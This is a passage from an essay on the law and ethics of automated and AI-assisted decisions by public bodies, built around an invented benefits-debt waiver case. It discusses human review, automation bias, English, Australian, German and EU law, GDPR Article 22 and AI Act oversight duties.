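Huq doubts that this would protect dignity. Going before an official can mean exposing one's failings to a powerful stranger who may be in a hurry or dislike the applicant. The woman in the invented case might tell a machine that she skips meals but be too ashamed to tell a person. He also suggests that the wish for a human listener may fade as people get used to machines. To those who hope for mercy from an official, he replies that nobody has a right to it.

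Huq takes more seriously the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused housing help after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only when one conscientious person looked into it. Huq answers that a right to a human decision has to be judged by all the decisions it affects. Reviewers also reverse correct decisions, and who appeals may depend more on wealth or education than on the strength of the case.

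To see when this objection holds, suppose the machine refuses 1,000 waivers, 100 of them wrongly. Suppose also that the officials who hear appeals are right 90% of the time, and that their mistakes are unrelated to the machine's.

| Who appeals | Wrong refusals corrected | Debts wrongly waived | Mistakes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 90 | 90 | 100 |
| 300, including 30 wrongly refused | 27 | 27 | 100 |
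| 300, including 80 wrongly refused | 72 | 22 | 50 |

When everyone appeals, or when appeals are unrelated to merit, review leaves the number of mistakes unchanged, but it still reduces harm if a wrong refusal is worse than a wrong waiver. When people with good cases are more likely to appeal, review halves the number of mistakes. Huq's objection is therefore much weaker if the machine is no more accurate than the reviewers, and an office could weaken it further by helping people to appeal.

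Huq tentatively proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead. At a minimum, the system would have to avoid flawed training data and meet the industry's usual standards. Regular audits would correct errors for everyone, including people who never complain. But a claimant can't tell from her own case whether a system is well calibrated, and the right wouldn't help her if a well-calibrated system made a mistake. Huq thinks such a mistake does not by itself wrong her, since criminal courts also convict some innocent people. But those courts hear every defendant and allow appeals, so the comparison supports both audits and review.

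He would not let a machine decide on hardship yet, because he thinks machines are unsuited to decisions with a moral element. He wrote this in 2020 about predictive models, and presents this unsuitability as a technical limit. If a language model judged hardship as well as officials do, that limit would no longer apply, and little else in his analysis would be a reason for the office not to use it.

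### Deciding, reviewing and signing

The arguments differ in how much they require a person to do:

| What the claimant is owed | Must a person decide first? | Is review by a person enough? | Is a signature enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons | No, if she can check the machine's reasons | Yes, if the reviewer explains the result | No |
| A person who takes responsibility | Yes, where the law gives discretion | Only if the reviewer decides afresh | No |
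| A hearing | No | Yes, if the reviewer can change the result | No |
| A process that seems fair | No | Probably | Often |

The office could satisfy most of these demands by letting the model decide first and having an official decide the case afresh if the claimant objects. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) describes appeal to a human judge as an important legal safeguard. Only the argument from responsibility clearly requires more than this, because no person would consider the cases of claimants who didn't appeal.

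It can be hard to tell whether an official is making a decision or just approving an algorithm's recommendation. McCann gives the example of an animal shelter where an algorithm recommends whether to let someone adopt a dog. An employee looks at the parts of the form that the algorithm highlights, scans the rest for a reason to disagree, finds none and follows the recommendation. McCann thinks the employee has exercised discretion. That is plausible for a simple form, but the employee is checking a recommendation they have already seen, and Green and Chen's experiments suggest that a score can change what people treat as important.

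McCann adds that an agency may stop officials from forming their own opinions if it demands a pace they can't keep up without the algorithm. Suppose the benefits office expects an official to finish 60 files in a day of seven and a half hours, which allows seven and a half minutes for each. If reading a file properly takes 15 minutes, the official can't read them all. The claimant would get a letter signed by a person, and would probably think the process fairer for that reason. But if she phoned to ask why her father's illness made no difference, the official might not know that she had mentioned it.

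## What the law requires of officials who use automated systems

Whether that letter would be lawful depends on the country and the legal duty the claimant relies on. Courts developed some of these duties long before computers, to stop officials from following a policy blindly or letting someone else decide. Legislatures have since added others that reserve certain decisions for people, give claimants rights against decisions made by machine alone, or require someone to oversee the system.

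### Listening and deciding for oneself

English courts do not let officials "fetter" a discretion, which means applying a policy so rigidly that no argument could change the result. In *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1971), a ministry that could make grants for industrial equipment refused them for any item costing less than £25. It therefore gave British Oxygen nothing for the more than £4 million the company had spent on gas cylinders at about £20 each. The House of Lords, then the highest court, upheld the refusal. It held that a ministry with many applications may adopt a policy so precise that it amounts to a rule, as long as it will listen to anyone with something new to say.

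The invented office may therefore keep its 1,200 limit, but it must consider the woman's letter and be willing to waive the debt despite the limit. In *AI and Public Law*, the UK Supreme Court judge Philip Sales (2025) warned that officials may come to rely on algorithms unthinkingly. He suggested that where Parliament has given someone a discretionary power, using a system that this person doesn't oversee may be unlawful.

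His reasoning best fits hand-written programs and simple scoring systems, because he describes systems that apply rigid criteria to every case. A language model might respond to a new argument in a letter more often than a tired clerk does. *British Oxygen* requires the authority to listen, but the judges had no reason to consider whether a machine could do so on its behalf.

Under the rule on delegation, a person to whom a statute gives a decision may take advice but must not let someone else dictate the result. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing* (1970), the housing minister refused permission to dig gravel on farmland because his policy was to refuse whenever the agriculture ministry objected. The court overturned the refusal because the agriculture minister had in effect made it. An official who always accepts an automated system's recommendation is in much the same position.

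Civil servants can decide in a minister's name, under a principle from the 1943 case *Carltona*, but Sales cautions against assuming that this extends to computers. A court might treat a computer's decision as unlawful delegation, according to *AI and public law* in Solicitors Journal. Parliament can remove this objection, and largely has for many British benefits through the Social Security Act 1998, which allows a computer to make decisions if an official is responsible for operating it. The Act's drafters probably had calculations in mind rather than decisions about whether to show mercy, and the rule against fettering discretion would still apply.

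### Inquiring into the case and the machine

Officials must also take reasonable steps to find out what they need to know. In the *Tameside* case, reported in 1977, a newly elected council had decided to keep its grammar schools, which select pupils, instead of replacing them with comprehensive schools. The education secretary ordered it to replace them because he doubted that it could select pupils in time when teachers were threatening not to cooperate. The House of Lords ruled against him. Lord Diplock said the education secretary had not found out whether the council could run a reasonably satisfactory selection without the teachers.

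Samiul Huq (2026) argues in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that this duty also covers AI that materially influences a decision. (He is not the Huq who proposed a right to a well-calibrated machine decision.) He says the authority should ask whether the system is suitable and reliable, and should inquire more thoroughly the more it relies on the system. Suppose the benefits office's supplier reports that its model was right in 900 of 1,000 test files. The office asks for a breakdown and learns that the model was right in only 12 of the 30 files about people caring for a relative. An official who knew this would read the woman's letter before accepting the recommendation, but one who knew only the 90% figure might not.

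In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that the police had breached their equality duty by using facial recognition without trying to satisfy themselves that the software wasn't biased by race or sex. Sales suggests that a duty modelled on *Tameside* could also include examining the risk of bias.

Courts are lenient in enforcing the duty to inquire. In a 2014 case about King Richard III's remains, the High Court held that it is mainly for the authority to decide how far to inquire. A court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough. The legal scholar Paul Craig questions whether this standard is strict enough for AI. Samiul Huq thinks it can work for AI, because the more an authority relies on a system, the less rational it is for the authority to know nothing about the system's reliability. An official can't test a model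 between cases, so in practice the office would have to run the tests and tell its staff where the model fails. According to the law firm Browne Jacobson's *AI in local decision making*, an authority may struggle to defend its decisions if it can't explain where its system's inputs come from or how good they are.

### Whether anyone made a decision

These duties apply to decisions, and an Australian court has held that a computer-generated letter was not a decision. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the tax office wrote to a man that it would accept a lump sum of about A$839,000, including interest. He borrowed the money and paid. The office then demanded more interest and said the letter had been a mistake. An officer had typed details into a template, a computer had generated the letter, and the officer had not checked the text before it was sent.

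Two of the three judges held that a decision requires a mental process of reaching a conclusion and some outward expression of that conclusion. The officer had never concluded that the office should cancel the remaining interest, so the office's letter to the man was not binding. Justice Kerr dissented because he thought the legal meaning of a decision had to adapt to automated systems, and that an agency should not be able to deny that something it had sent out as a decision was one.

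On the majority's reasoning, the invented office might be able to send the woman an automated letter cancelling her debt and still demand the 900 later. If a computer refused the waiver, she might have no "decision" to challenge under statutes that let courts review decisions. An agency would then face less legal control when it gave a case less thought. The ruling may be narrower, because the letter in *Pintarich* didn't match what the officer meant to do. An agency that chooses to automate its decisions does mean to act on the computer's results. The Australian parliament has avoided the problem in some areas, including social security law, by treating a program's decision as the responsible official's own. This makes clear who is legally answerable, though the official may never have heard of the case.

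British data protection law is moving towards Kerr's view. Draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator, proposes an "expansive" meaning of "decision", according to the law firm Wiggin's *Automated decision making*.

After Robodebt, a royal commission recommended a legal framework for automation in Australian government services. By July 2026, the Attorney-General was leading federal work to regulate automated decisions, as iTnews reported in *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. A narrower duty starts on 10 December 2026, when organisations must explain in their privacy policies how they use personal information in automated decisions that significantly affect people. This may apply even where a person makes the final decision, according to HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes*. The regulator's announcement, OAIC's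 *New resources on transparency for use of AI and automated decision-making* (2026), refers to programs that "make or inform" decisions. The woman could therefore learn from a privacy policy that the office uses a score, but not what part the score played in her case.

### Reserving discretion for people

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act lets an agency fully automate a decision only if a law permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of assessment (Covilla, 2024, *Artificial Intelligence and Administrative Discretion*). An agency has a margin of assessment when it can judge whether the law's conditions are met without a court substituting its own view.

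German courts recognise such a margin only in particular fields, such as marking examinations. They usually treat a vague condition like "hardship" as having one correct legal meaning, which judges can check in full. If a statute required an agency to waive a debt whenever recovery would cause hardship, section 35a might therefore allow a law to automate the whole decision, even though deciding what counts as hardship takes considerable judgement. If the statute says only that the agency "may" waive the debt, section 35a forbids full automation because the agency has the legal authority to choose, regardless of how hard that choice would be to codify.

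German benefits agencies follow a separate code, which allows full automation when there is no reason for an official to handle the case. The agency must also consider relevant facts that the claimant reports but the automated procedure would miss. This requirement seems to fit the woman's letter exactly, but the agency has to read the letter to find out that her case needs an official.

Section 35a prohibits only complete automation, so an official could still use a machine to help analyse complicated facts. According to Covilla, critics nevertheless object that the section excludes machines even where they could help with such analysis. Estonia considered a draft law that would have let rule-based programs make discretionary decisions under guidelines listing the available options. Critics said it ignored machine learning and made no provision for cases where human judgement is essential.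 The authorities shelved the draft for political reasons. Spanish law on automated decisions doesn't mention discretion, so Covilla infers that agencies may automate it. However, Spain's non-binding Digital Rights Charter calls for statutory authorisation and safeguards.

Section 35a requires an official to take part in a discretionary decision, but its wording doesn't define how much the official must do. It relies on the assumption that an official who takes part will also weigh the case.

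### Rights against decisions by machine alone

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Privacy Track's *Automated Individual Decision-Making* summarises the exceptions, which cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Where an organisation relies on consent or a contract, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must contain its own suitable safeguards.

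Regulators enforce the right. The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and for telling them too little about it. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and concerned incidents between 2018 and 2022, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The fine is the second-largest under European privacy law, as Gore-Langton (2026) reported in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights*. Uber has appealed.

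An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 by having a person sign each decision. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated how likely people were to repay, and a bank refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied information and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, neither SCHUFA nor the bank would have had to answer for the automated part.

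The same reasoning could apply to a benefits office whose officials nearly always follow a score. But the Dane County trial showed that frequent agreement with a score doesn't prove that officials rely on it. Covilla reads *SCHUFA* as permitting automated discretion with safeguards, but the case concerned a private loan, so it is weak authority on what officials may do.

The UK has loosened its version of Article 22. Since 5 February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has generally allowed organisations to make significant decisions by machine alone if they follow a new Article 22C, which requires them to tell the person about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The rules are stricter for sensitive data, including health data. If a model read the woman's letter and decided alone, it would probably use health data about her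 and her father. The office would then need either her explicit consent to all the processing behind the decision, or both a law that required or authorised the decision and a substantial public interest. An arrears formula that used only income and rent would not face these stricter rules, so the law makes it harder to automate the decision that takes more of her circumstances into account.

These safeguards apply only if there is no "meaningful human involvement". According to the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a person's involvement is meaningful if they can really influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority, discretion and competence to change it. In the ICO's hiring example, a manager reads the answers of candidates whom the software rates green, but only glances at those rated red before rejecting them. The ICO counts these rejections as solely automated,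 even though a person clicked the button. Designing the system beforehand doesn't count as meaningful involvement either, because the designers can't alter the result in a particular case.

An office that told its staff to check every file, but gave them time to read only those marked "waive", would probably fail the ICO's test for people whose files were not marked. That makes the test stricter than it first appears, but it comes from a regulator and not from the Act. The ICO put out its revised guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), for consultation in March. The Act also lets a minister define meaningful involvement by regulation, if both Houses of Parliament approve, so a government could lower the standard.

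Samiul Huq points out that even a strict test would leave a gap, because the safeguards in Article 22C do not apply if an official is meaningfully involved, however much AI influenced the result. The campaign group EPIC also criticises the ICO's guidance for covering an "extremely narrow area" of automated decisions. The woman would keep her rights under public law and general data protection law, and LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London councils, notes that these often require human review and transparency too. But Article 22C treats a person's involvement as a substitute for telling her about the machine. The experiments by Green and Chen are evidence against that approach, because a score seemed to change how much weight people gave to risk, even though they were free to ignore the score.

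### Overseeing high-risk systems

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or override it, and stop the system. An organisation that uses such a system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The high-risk list in Annex III includes systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim essential benefits, so it would probably cover a model that helped to recover benefit debts. A simple program that only applies rules written by people generally falls outside the Act, so an income calculation like Robodebt's might not be covered.

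These duties don't apply yet. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that an amending regulation moved the date for Annex III systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, without changing the oversight duties. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) says the Act already applies in part and will take full effect in 2028. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendment only provided more time.

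Article 14 is more realistic than a rule that only requires a person in the process, because it explicitly mentions automation bias and puts duties on the designer as well as the official. But it still depends on suitable people with suitable tools being able to catch the machine's mistakes, and Green's review of oversight policies gives reason to doubt that they can. An authority could use the delay to test this on its own staff, for example by inserting files with known errors and counting how many the overseers catch.

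### Risk scores in sentencing

American courts have dealt with the same problem by regulating the judge's reasons. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The sentencing judge referred to his high scores from COMPAS, the commercial risk tool. Loomis argued that the scores relied on data about groups rather than about him, and that he couldn't challenge them because the company kept its method secret.

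In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected both arguments but limited how judges may use the tool, as Daly explains in *Artificial Administration in Action*. Judges must consider warnings that the method is secret, that nobody had yet validated the tool for Wisconsin's population, that some studies suggested it might overrate the risk of minority offenders, and that such tools need constant monitoring. The score cannot be the determining factor, and the judge must explain other factors that "independently support" the sentence. In a separate opinion, Justice Shirley Abrahamson would also have required judges to evaluate the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance on the record.

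Daly sees the ruling as an attempt to keep moral judgement in sentencing while allowing help from a machine but, given automation bias, doubts that the compromise will last. The duty to give independent reasons is also easy to satisfy once a judge has chosen a sentence. A judge who would have given two years but gives four after seeing the score can still cite the offender's record and the danger he caused. Both reasons may be sound without explaining the extra two years. The warnings may make a judge more sceptical, but they include no guidance on how far to discount a score.

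### When a machine may assist an official

These rules do not generally forbid officials from using AI when they exercise discretion. Sales thinks this could be lawful if the official can show meaningful oversight of the decision, has the authority and competence to change it, and has considered all the relevant data. He also thinks courts should examine whether the system's inputs relate to the purpose of the decision, how well the system performs in real use, and how important the facts it leaves out are.

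The arrears formula would be hard to square with these conditions, because it predicts missed rent and the regulation's test is hardship. Sales warns that an official who uses a system's output for a decision it wasn't meant to support may be relying on an irrelevant consideration. The official could treat the 0.37 as some evidence about money, but would still have to consider the father's illness and be able to explain why it did or didn't matter. Oswald (2018), in *Algorithm-assisted decision-making in the public sector*, suggests that the reasons should also record any disagreement the official had with the algorithm's output, and why the official followed it anyway.

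Covilla goes further and argues that machines can exercise some discretion without a person. For example, a health authority can't inspect every fruit seller, so officials choose some based on past violations, experience or a hunch. A machine could choose them from patterns in the records. Covilla would allow this only for specified kinds of decision that do not affect fundamental rights. If someone appeals, the official who hears the case should consider relevant facts even if the algorithm didn't. This seems sensible for fruit sellers, but the choice of whom to investigate can matter much more elsewhere. Sales describes an opaque algorithm that the DWP used to choose which Universal Credit claims to investigate. An investigation can be a serious burden for someone living on that money.

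The rules give different results for the official who has to finish 60 files a day. Suppose she sees "recover", glances at the file and signs:

| Legal technique | What it assumes about the person | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Rule against fettering | She is open to persuasion | Unlawful if nothing in the letter could have changed her mind |
| Duty to inquire | The authority can find out what it needs | Unlawful only if no reasonable authority would have stopped there |
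| *Pintarich* majority | She reaches a conclusion before the letter goes out | Probably a decision, because she meant to accept the advice |
| Section 35a | Taking part means weighing the case | Unclear, because the section doesn't define how much she must do |
| UK GDPR, Article 22C | Her real influence protects the claimant | Probably solely automated, so the safeguards apply |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Training and good design let her catch errors | From December 2027, the office may be in breach if she lacks the means to oversee the system |
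| *Loomis*, if she were sentencing | She can justify the result without the score | Inadequate unless she gives independent reasons |

If she instead read every file carefully but had come to treat arrears as the main question, she would satisfy most of these rules. The best objection would be that she had asked the wrong question, which is also unlawful under *Tameside*, but her written reasons might not show that she had.

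Claimants also have to prove what happened. English courts reviewing official decisions rarely order disclosure of documents or hear witnesses, and a claim must normally begin within three months. Within that time, the woman would have to discover that a model had processed her letter and find an expert who could explain the model. Sales proposes that courts extend the deadline where necessary, expect authorities to explain their systems before a claim begins, and shift the burden of explanation to the authority when there are signs of a wider fault.

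England's Law Commission, which advises on law reform, considers judicial review "not well-suited" to scrutinising automated decisions and has begun a project on whether public bodies need new legislation, according to Legal Futures' *Automated decision-making among new Law Commission projects*. Until Parliament acts, an English claimant who suspects that nobody read her letter must rely mostly on duties that judges designed for human officials. New Zealand's justice minister asked for a similar review in April 2026, according to the New Zealand Law Commission's *Law Commission to review automated decision-making by government* (2026).
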